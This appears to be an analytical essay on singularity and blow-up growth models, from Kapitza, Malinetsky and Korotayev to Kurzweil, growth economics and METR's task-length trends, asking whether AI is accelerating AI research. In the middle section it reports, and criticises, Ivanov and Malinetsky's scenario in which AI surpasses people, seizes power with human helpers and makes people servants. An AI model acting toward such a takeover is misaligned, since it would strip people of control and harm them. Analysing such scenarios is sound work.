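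Malinetsky and his co-authors, like Kurdyumov, treat blow-up as an approximation that fails when limiting factors take over. Here, growth slowed sharply within one generation. They conclude that humanity is passing the sharpest turn in its history and that computing, with the cultural changes it brings, may play the decisive role, because it could destroy the ability that produced the growth. They argue that a flood of useless information makes people value all information less and withdraw from one another. Their example is the Moscow metro, where nine out of ten seated passengers stare at their phones.

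The dates do not fit this very well, although a blow-up time of 2025 adds some drama to an article on AI published that year. The growth rate had been falling since 1963, when few people had ever seen a computer, so computers did not start the turn. Modern AI arrived when much of the turn was over.

The equation also has no term for AI or computers. Someone could add machines to Podlazov's version by counting them, along with people, as inventors of life-saving technologies, but the population would still stop at the same ceiling. AI could transform everything except the size of the population without changing the curve. Volnov and Malinetsky come close to admitting this when they write that the era of quantitative growth is over and that new qualities must follow, since a model of total population leaves those qualities out.

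Another difficulty is that Malinetsky treats the internet and social networks first as aids to self-organisation and then as threats to it. In 2020 he and his co-authors praised them for letting people help and warn strangers far away. Both effects may well be real, but to find out which is stronger, he would need a way to measure self-organisation. The only measure he offers is past population growth. That measure no longer works, since growth is now slowing because people have fewer children.

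### A digital prison or a limited assistant

Malinetsky and colleagues describe two possible futures. In one, a small elite runs an "electronic prison" without walls and can see at any moment where people are and what they are doing. Most people hardly notice, because they have become childish. This idea draws on the psychologist Eric Berne, who distinguished a Child, a Parent and an Adult in every personality. The Child expects somebody else to know what to do, while the Adult takes responsibility. Malinetsky and colleagues think life with computers strengthens the Child, and they cite a list of the highest-grossing films, which includes *Star Wars* and *Harry Potter* but few films for adults. This is weak evidence, since films for the whole family sell more tickets.

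They attribute this future to Klaus Schwab, the founder of the World Economic Forum, and his idea of a Fourth Industrial Revolution. They quote his milestones, including a trillion sensors connected to the internet and smartphones for 90 percent of people. These were expectations of what people would be using by 2025, not a plan for control. They also print a graph of incomes from 1988 to 2008, which ends too early to show anything about modern AI. Surveillance is a more serious worry, and Malinetsky's other articles cite Edward Snowden's disclosures about American monitoring, as well as social rating systems that use purchases and facial recognition to restrict credit or travel.

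In the other future, people organise themselves around shared goals, and AI is an assistant with a clearly defined set of tasks. Ivanov and Malinetsky (2026), in *Социальный и гуманитарный контексты искусственного интеллекта* (The Social and Humanitarian Contexts of Artificial Intelligence), use the theory of risk to argue for this future. They multiply the gain or loss in each scenario by its probability and add up the results to get the expected utility S. They warn that decision-makers often leave out disasters that seem almost impossible. If a project has a 99 percent chance of gaining 10 and a 1 percent chance of losing 2,000, S is 9.9 when the disaster is left out and −10.1 when it is included.

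Ivanov and Malinetsky illustrate the disaster they have in mind with a diagram called the "intellectual cross", which Ivanov had used before. It plots human and machine IQ against time. In the diagram, people first teach AI, then the two learn from each other, and after a bifurcation point AI gains the advantage and turns people into servants. Ivanov and Malinetsky think AI would have human help in seizing power, because some people always side with the winner.

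Two lines can cross, however, without any change in the number or stability of a system's states, so the crossing alone is not a bifurcation. The article also gives some AI systems an IQ of 150 to 160 and Nobel laureates 140 to 150. By those figures the lines have already crossed, and the limited assistant would have to be more intelligent than its masters from the start. The article adds that life is not an IQ contest, which is sensible but makes the diagram much less useful.

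They doubt that anyone can make such an assistant fully trustworthy, and illustrate the problem with Newton's method for solving z³ = 1. The method improves a guess z by repeatedly replacing it with (2z³ + 1)/(3z²). The equation has three complex solutions, and the sets of starting guesses that lead to them form a fractal pattern. A starting guess of −1 leads to the solution 1, but changing the guess to −1 + 0.2i leads to the solution near −0.5 + 0.87i. They argue that a slight change in the data can similarly make a neural network recognise the wrong thing.

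Neural networks do sometimes fail like this, though an equation with three solutions cannot show how often. The paper's claim that nobody knows a network's weights or can correct its faults is too strong. Developers can read every weight and retrain the network, but they often cannot tell what the weights mean or be sure that retraining has completely removed a fault.

### Jobs, productivity and a forecast that keeps moving

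Malinetsky repeatedly cites a forecast by the AI specialist Kai-Fu Lee about American workers, with a time frame of "10 to 15 years". The book he takes it from came out in Russian in 2019, so the forecast should refer to 2029 to 2034. Malinetsky has kept repeating the same interval in later years, which makes the predicted dates later than Lee's.

| Year of Malinetsky's text | What he says will happen in 10 to 15 years | Dates this implies |
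|---|---|---|
| 2020 | AI will be technically able to replace 40 to 50% of US workers | 2030–2035 |
| 2023 | Half of US workers will lose their present work | 2033–2038 |
| 2025 | Half will lose it, or more than half in the abstract | 2035–2040 |
| 2026 | Half will lose it | 2036–2041 |

The claim has also become stronger. An employer who can replace a worker may still not do so because of cost, law or customers' preferences. By late 2026 far fewer than half of American workers had lost their jobs to machines, but even the original dates are still some years away.

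The forecast is hard to reconcile with Malinetsky's view that computers have done little for the economy. He relies on a 2017 magazine article by Gurova and Polunin about multifactor productivity, which is output per combined unit of labour and capital. US growth in this measure peaked at 2.5 percent a year in the 1960s. Ivanov and Malinetsky say it is now almost a tenth of that, close to the 0.2 percent they give for the Middle Ages. Productivity doubles in 28 years if it grows at 2.5 percent a year, and in about 280 years if it grows at 0.25 percent.

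The figures stop in 2015, so they are not evidence about recent AI. Malinetsky is also careless in citing a study by the economist Robert Solow, which he dates to 2007 in one article and to the 1980s in another. He says the study found significant gains from computers only in the industry that makes them.

If machines replaced half of all workers over 15 years while output stayed the same, output per remaining worker would double, growing by 4.7 percent a year. This is a different measure from multifactor productivity, but a change of that size would be hard to miss in either. AI could still raise productivity a great deal even if computers have done little so far, but then the past record can't be used to predict AI's effect. The 2026 article deals with this better than the earlier ones because it predicts "superfluous people" only if productivity rises as hoped.

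Some of Malinetsky's other remarks about AI have become outdated or were doubtful to begin with. In 2026 he and Ivanov wrote that AI did not yet program very well, although it was already writing most of the code at leading laboratories. He has also said several times that computers killed chess. Computers have beaten the best players since 1997, yet online chess has attracted a huge new audience. People evidently still enjoy some things that machines do better, which is encouraging for the culture he wants to protect.

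### Plans for the state and the schools

Malinetsky wants Russia to set goals for the next 20, 30 or 50 years. In his July 2026 column *Вызов науки* (The Challenge of Science), he argues that leaders cannot make good decisions without people who work at the edge of the unknown. His models are the Soviet nuclear and space programmes, each of which had its own ministry. In 2023 he proposed a ministry for the mathematical and computer industry and a 200- to 250-fold increase in AI spending. He put Russia's spending at a three-hundredth of China's, so the increase would raise it to between two thirds and five sixths of the Chinese level.

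A race of this kind is hard to reconcile with his wish to limit AI. He answers that the Soviet Union and the United States could agree to cut their warheads because their forces were comparable, and he expects the same to hold for computer security. But the two powers first built enough weapons to destroy each other many times over, and by his own account a computer error could decide everything while the two sides are still catching up.

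He argues that schools should teach less material and concentrate on the essentials, or order parameters, of each subject, because a person can weigh only five to seven factors in a decision and mastering a profession takes about 10,000 pages. He would merge literature and history into a new subject about understanding people, and his 2023 article with Volnov allots it 60 to 70 percent of school time. He would also abolish the national school-leaving exam and let teachers remove disruptive pupils.

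He justifies these reforms by saying that education has collapsed in all the post-Soviet states, and cites the 2018 PISA tests of 15-year-olds. But in the results he lists, Russia scored 488 points in mathematics, against an average of 489 for the mostly rich countries of the OECD. Estonia, another post-Soviet state, came eighth with 523.

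## Kurzweil's singularity and the lessons for AI forecasting, 2005 to 2026

Malinetsky and the American inventor Ray Kurzweil both write about a turning point in the first half of this century, but they disagree about what changes. Malinetsky starts from population growth, which he says was slowing when computers arrived, while Kurzweil bases his argument on computers and expects change to keep getting faster.

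### Kurzweil's two dates

The technological singularity is the predicted point at which machine intelligence passes human intelligence and makes change too fast to foresee. Kostina (2020), in *Цифровое общество*, traces the term to the mathematician Vernor Vinge in 1983 and credits Kurzweil with popularizing it. In *The Singularity Is Near* (2005), Kurzweil argued that progress speeds up because each generation of technology helps people build the next, which he called the law of accelerating returns. His main evidence was that the amount of computing a dollar buys had grown at least exponentially since about 1900, through five kinds of hardware, from electromechanical calculators to chips. Whenever one kind neared its limits, another replaced it, so Kurzweil was much less troubled than Malinetsky by the approaching end of Moore's law.

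Kurzweil expected AI to reach human level by 2029 and the singularity to come in 2045. He based the later date on a comparison of computers with human brains. He put the capacity of one brain at 10¹⁶ calculations per second, and of all human brains together at 10²⁶. He expected a thousand dollars to buy the capacity of one brain around 2020 and of all human brains by 2045. If the world then spent a trillion dollars a year on computing, it would add 10³⁵ calculations per second each year, a billion times the capacity of all human brains.

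Kurzweil's date of 2045 depends on his choice of a billion as the threshold, and this curve is still finite at that point. On his figures, computing per dollar grows tenfold every two and a half years, so a threshold of a million would have given a date around 2037.

Kurzweil kept both dates in *The Singularity Is Nearer* (2024). His forecast of human-level AI by 2029 seemed extreme in 2005, but some specialists now expect it sooner. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (November 2026), by the AI Futures Project's forecasters, predicted that AI able to replace the best human AI researchers would probably arrive in 2027 unless developers deliberately slowed down.

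The comparison below is not Malinetsky's. In their article on AI and culture, Akhromeeva, Malinetsky and Posashkov discuss Harari, Tegmark and Schwab, but not Kurzweil.

| | Kapitza and Malinetsky | Kurzweil |
|---|---|---|
| What grows | The number of people | Computing per dollar, and with it machine intelligence |
| Law of growth | Hyperbolic, until the cut-off | Exponential, with a slowly rising rate |
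| Critical date | The blow-up time of 2025, or the middle of the transition in 2000 to 2007 | 2045, when computing passes a chosen threshold |
| What follows | A stable population and a change in culture | Ever faster change, as people merge with machines |

Both forecasts could come true, since the population can level off while computing keeps growing. They conflict only if a single law governs population and technology. Andrey Korotayev, who studies long-run history at the Higher School of Economics in Moscow, thinks a single law governs both.

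### Two lists of turning points

Kurzweil's book also has charts headed "Countdown to Singularity", which plot turning points in history against the time until the next one. For one chart he used a list of 27 milestones by Theodore Modis, a researcher in Geneva. It runs from the formation of the Milky Way 10 billion years ago to the internet and the decoding of the human genome. At about the same time, the Moscow physicist Alexander Panov drew up a list of 20 "biosphere revolutions", from the origin of life to the collapse of the socialist bloc in 1991. Neither knew of the other's work, and they had no sources in common.

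Korotayev (2018), in *Сингулярность XXI века в контексте Большой истории*, analysed both lists in the same way. He divided one year by the time from each turning point to the next, which gives a rate of turning points per year. He then looked for the blow-up time that gave the best fit. The results, with y for the rate and t for the calendar year, were

y = 2.054/(2029 − t)^1.003 for Modis's list

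y = 1.886/(2027 − t)^1.01 for Panov's list

Each formula accounts for about 99.9 percent of the variation in the rate. With the numerator rounded to 2, they give roughly one turning point per thousand years around the time of Christ and one per century around 1829. Kurzweil had called this pattern exponential, but Korotayev found that a hyperbola fits much better. He also noted that Kurzweil himself had printed a graph of a hyperbola a few pages later, to explain what mathematicians mean by a singularity.

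Taken literally, the first formula gives a turning point on the scale of the Industrial Revolution every year and a half by 2026. Korotayev did not believe this, because population had followed almost the same curve, with almost the same blow-up time, and left it in the early 1970s. World economic output had also stopped accelerating around 1973. He therefore interpreted the late 2020s as a sign of an inflection, after which development would slow for a long time, and thought the slowdown had probably begun decades earlier. He repeated this conclusion in *The Twenty-First-Century Singularity in the Big History Perspective* (Korotayev, 2020). Modis had reached a similar view of his own list, placing the fastest change around 2000.

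The near-perfect fit is less impressive than it looks. Korotayev reports an objection by Sergey Tsirel, another Russian student of long-run history, that the way the formulas are constructed forces the exponent to be 1. A made-up list of events from 10 billion years ago, 1 billion years ago, and so on down to ten years ago shows why. The gap after each event is 0.9 of its age, so the rate of events is 1.11 divided by the age. This is an exact hyperbola with an exponent of 1 and its blow-up at the present day, whatever the events were. Anyone who records recent history in more detail than ancient history will produce something similar.

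The blow-up time then depends largely on when the author made the list and how they did the calculation. In 1909 the historian Henry Adams got 1921 by one method and 2025 by another. In 2001 Sergey Grinchenko got 1981 from his own series. Panov and Korotayev applied different methods to the same list and got 2004 and 2027 respectively. Korotayev was impressed that two independent lists agreed so closely, but he accepted that the match with the 1960 population date was largely a coincidence. His case for a slowdown is better than his case for a law, because it rests on measurements of population and output rather than on a choice of memorable events.

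His later dates are hard to reconcile. In an interview with the university's magazine IQ.HSE during the coronavirus pandemic, he said that one singularity had already occurred in 2018, that a new wave of innovation would begin around 2030, and that the next singularity would come in 2106, give or take 20 to 30 years. He based this on the shrinking length of four great periods of production, from 30,000 years for hunting and gathering to an expected 135 to 160 years for the present "cyber" period. In *Мир стоит на пороге эпохи технологической сингулярности*, Akaev, Ilyin and Korotayev (2025) put the probability of human-level AI by 2027 to 2029 "close to one", because those dates coincided with the evolutionary singularity.

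Human-level AI may well arrive in those years, but the two lists are a poor reason to expect it, because neither contains any measurement of AI. Panov himself, in slides for a 2018 talk on the prospects of AI, saw no sign that strong AI was possible in the foreseeable future. Korotayev used the same dates to argue first for a slowdown and then for an AI breakthrough. The two could happen together, but dates that fit either outcome don't help much with forecasting.

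### Growth that can start again

Sergey Malkov of Moscow State University gives a more flexible account in *Regimes with exacerbation in the history of mankind* (2019), treating hyperbolic growth as a temporary process that follows a technological revolution. Farming, bronze, iron and machines each widened the niche in which people could live. Growth sped up as people filled the wider niche, then slowed as they approached its limits. On this view, a singularity marks the end of the first phase of a transition. Malkov considers the Axial Age, from the 8th century BC to the beginning of our era, when iron tools spread, the closest analogue to the present.

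In lecture slides from 2024, Malkov called the 19th and 20th centuries the "age of growth" and the 21st a time of global slowdown. But his model allows growth to start again, which Kapitza's does not. If AI opened a new niche as iron and steam did, another acceleration could follow, but the model can't be used to predict whether AI will do so.

Tsirel (2014) warned more generally in *О том, что будет после точки сингулярности* that although hyperbolic models describe past population well, attempts to extend them always bring in further assumptions, such as a stable world population or falling births. For AI forecasts, the most important assumption is about who produces new ideas.

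### Ideas, people and AI workers

In *Сложность социальных связей и сингулярность Дьякова–Винджа* (2012), Izmailov and Poizner expected the flow of scientific knowledge to shrink as humanity approached a steady state, and discussed the technological singularity as a way to sustain that flow. Growth economists have modelled this idea mathematically.

The economist Michael Kremer published the best-known version in 1993. More people have more ideas, better technology feeds more people, and the larger population has still more ideas. For evidence he looked at regions that rising seas had separated at the end of the last ice age. By 1500 the larger ones, which could hold more people, had the more advanced technology. In its simplest form the model has the same equation as Podlazov's, with A for the level of technology and N for the number of people:

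dA/dt = NA/C

A grows hyperbolically as long as N rises in proportion to A. When N stops growing, A grows only exponentially, and when N falls, A grows more slowly still. The demographic transition broke the loop because people stopped having more children as they became richer.

If AI systems can do research, and better technology pays for more of them, then N in the equation counts AI workers as well as people. The feedback between technology and N then resumes even if the human population is shrinking, because a company that becomes richer can still buy more computers. This is a serious problem for anyone who uses the population slowdown to predict a slowdown in AI, since births fell for family reasons that don't apply to chips.

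In 2020 David Roodman fitted a model of this family to 12,000 years of world output and got a median blow-up time of 2047. In 2021 Tom Davidson, then a researcher at the foundation Open Philanthropy, examined whether AI could raise growth to 30 percent a year. The economist Rostislav Kapeliushnikov (2025), in *Искусственный интеллект и проблема сингулярности в экономике*, uses Davidson's work to show that at that rate world output would double every two or three years, instead of every 20 to 30 as it does now. After 25 years it would be about 700 times as large.

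Kapeliushnikov distinguishes two kinds of economic singularity. In the first, the growth rate keeps rising but is finite at every date. The second is a blow-up regime, which he considers physically impossible. But growth could follow such a curve for two or three decades before reaching a limit, which would be enough to make people many times richer.

### Bottlenecks and harder ideas

Kapeliushnikov doubts that even this will happen soon. His main theoretical argument concerns bottlenecks. If AI learns to do nine weeks of a ten-week project instantly, the project still takes one week, so it speeds up only tenfold. The same can happen to a whole economy. When machines make some goods very cheaply, people spend a smaller share of their income on them and a larger share on whatever machines still can't do. The slow sectors then determine overall growth. Economists call this Baumol's cost disease.

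The outcome depends on how easily buyers and producers can replace one thing with another. If this is easy, spending moves towards the fast sectors and growth accelerates. Kapeliushnikov cites the economist William Nordhaus, who calls this case "Baumol euphoria" and estimates that automating 80 percent of tasks would be enough for explosive growth. Kapeliushnikov expects people to go on wanting human nurses, priests and athletes. He may be right, but that demand need not slow technical research, such as work on batteries. The loop depends on whether any task in research, or in making the machines that do it, still needs people.

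His second argument is that ideas are getting harder to find. He cites an estimate by Nicholas Bloom and colleagues that, in the United States, doubling the stock of ideas halves the rate at which new ones arrive. He concludes that with such steep diminishing returns, ever-accelerating growth is practically impossible. This would follow if the number of researchers grew only in step with the stock of ideas, because the two effects would cancel and new ideas would arrive at a constant pace. But AI workers could also produce more AI workers. With R for their number and s for the share of output they reinvest, a simple model is

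dA/dt = R/A and dR/dt = sAR

The first equation includes the halving that Bloom's group found. The second assumes that each worker's output rises in proportion to A. These equations have the solution

A = 3/(s(t_f − t)) and R = 9/(s²(t_f − t)³)

Both quantities become infinite at t_f. Ideas get harder to find, but the number of workers looking for them grows faster. The model assumes, however, that AI workers need nothing that is in fixed supply, such as human judgement, land or energy. The argument from bottlenecks is therefore the stronger of the two, since diminishing returns alone do not prevent a blow-up once AI can do everything.

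Kapeliushnikov also points out that even China at its fastest did not grow by more than about 10 percent a year. He cites the researcher Ben Garfinkel, who thinks economic growth rose in a few jumps and that the acceleration appears smooth only because gaps in the data have been filled in. Vishnevsky took a similar view of population. If they are right, growth has accelerated suddenly in the past, but there is no curve from which to calculate when it will do so again.

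If explosive growth were near, Kapeliushnikov adds, some signs should already be visible, just as industry grew faster than the rest of the economy before the Industrial Revolution had a noticeable effect on total output. In 2021, Nordhaus published six tests of this kind using American data, including faster productivity growth and a rising share of income going to capital. Four were clearly negative and two were unclear or weakly positive. They don't cover more recent AI. Kapeliushnikov also repeats his remark that AI had not made a single scientific discovery, but AI has since solved a Millennium Prize problem.

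### A worked example

A measure of AI ability from METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, shows how much the choice of curve matters. METR rates tasks by how long a skilled person would need to do them, and finds the task length at which a model succeeds half the time. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* (November 2026), METR reported that this length doubles about every 3.6 months on its largely software tasks. It was about an hour in March 2025, and the best public models now reach up to 27 hours.

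Suppose, purely as an illustration, that task length follows 1/(t_f − t)^k and that the next doubling will take 3.6 months. The time left before blow-up is then

3.6/(1 − 2^(−1/k)) months

The table starts from 27 hours and assumes that the next doubling takes 3.6 months. The time left before the singularity is then about 7 months for k = 1 and 17 months for k = 3. As k increases, the date moves later without limit and the curve approaches an exponential. If 3.6 months is instead the length of the most recent doubling, the time left for k = 1 falls to 3.6 months.

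| Months from now | Exponential | Hyperbolic, k = 3 | Hyperbolic, k = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 48 hours | 48 hours | 46 hours |
| 6 | 86 hours | 96 hours | 162 hours |
| 12 | 272 hours | 886 hours | Past the blow-up time |

For the first three months, the curves are nearly the same. After six months, the gap between the exponential and the k = 3 curve is only about 12 percent, which would be easy to miss in measurements of this kind. The difference becomes obvious only after most of the time before blow-up has passed.

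Past growth is a better test of these models. With k = 1, the increase from 1 hour to 27 hours would have taken about 187 months, because the early doublings would have been very slow. It would have taken 35 months with k = 3, and 17 months with steady doubling every 3.6 months. It actually took 20 months. The comparison is rough because METR has since moved to harder tasks, but the record is much closer to exponential growth than to either hyperbola.

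### Is AI speeding up AI research?

A feedback loop could still be starting, in which case past growth would not show it. The clearest sign would be several doublings in a row, each shorter than the last. For k = 3, the doublings would take 3.6, 2.9 and 2.3 months. But doublings can also get shorter because companies spend more on computers and staff, and they cannot keep increasing that spending at a faster and faster rate forever. To detect the loop, researchers need to know whether AI's own contribution speeds up progress when resources stay the same.

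Reports from late 2026 differ on whether AI is speeding up its own development. According to Decrypt's article *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (October 2026), Google DeepMind found no significant speed-up in its own AI progress, although AI wrote most of its production code. Its internal index of capability had risen at a steady rate, and about 88 percent of code changes still needed a person to steer or contribute. This is the kind of bottleneck Kapeliushnikov describes. But in November the laboratory's chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, called AI's help in building its successors a major factor in recent gains, as The News International reported in *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases*. The two statements are hard to reconcile unless something changed within weeks or they refer to different kinds of gain.

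The strongest sign of acceleration is the record of pretraining loss that OpenAI published in November. Pretraining loss measures how badly a model predicts text it has not seen, in this case OpenAI's own code. In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, METR calculated that the loss had fallen about seven times faster since early 2026 than from 2022 through 2025, although standard scaling laws would suggest a slowdown. A single jump to a faster pace fits Garfinkel's steps as well as a hyperbola. The loss figures also do not separate the contribution of AI from that of human researchers and extra computing.

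When the AI Futures Project shortened its forecasts, it relied mainly on an estimate that AI was already speeding up research at one laboratory. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (November 2026), Epoch AI, a research group that studies AI trends, tested six recent models on tasks from its own work. No model met the standard Epoch expects of its employees on any task. In research, the models reused existing ideas, relied on first attempts and struggled to pick out the key findings. If people still have to choose the questions and judge the answers, their speed limits how fast the loop of AI speeding up AI research can run, even when AI does nearly all the work in between.
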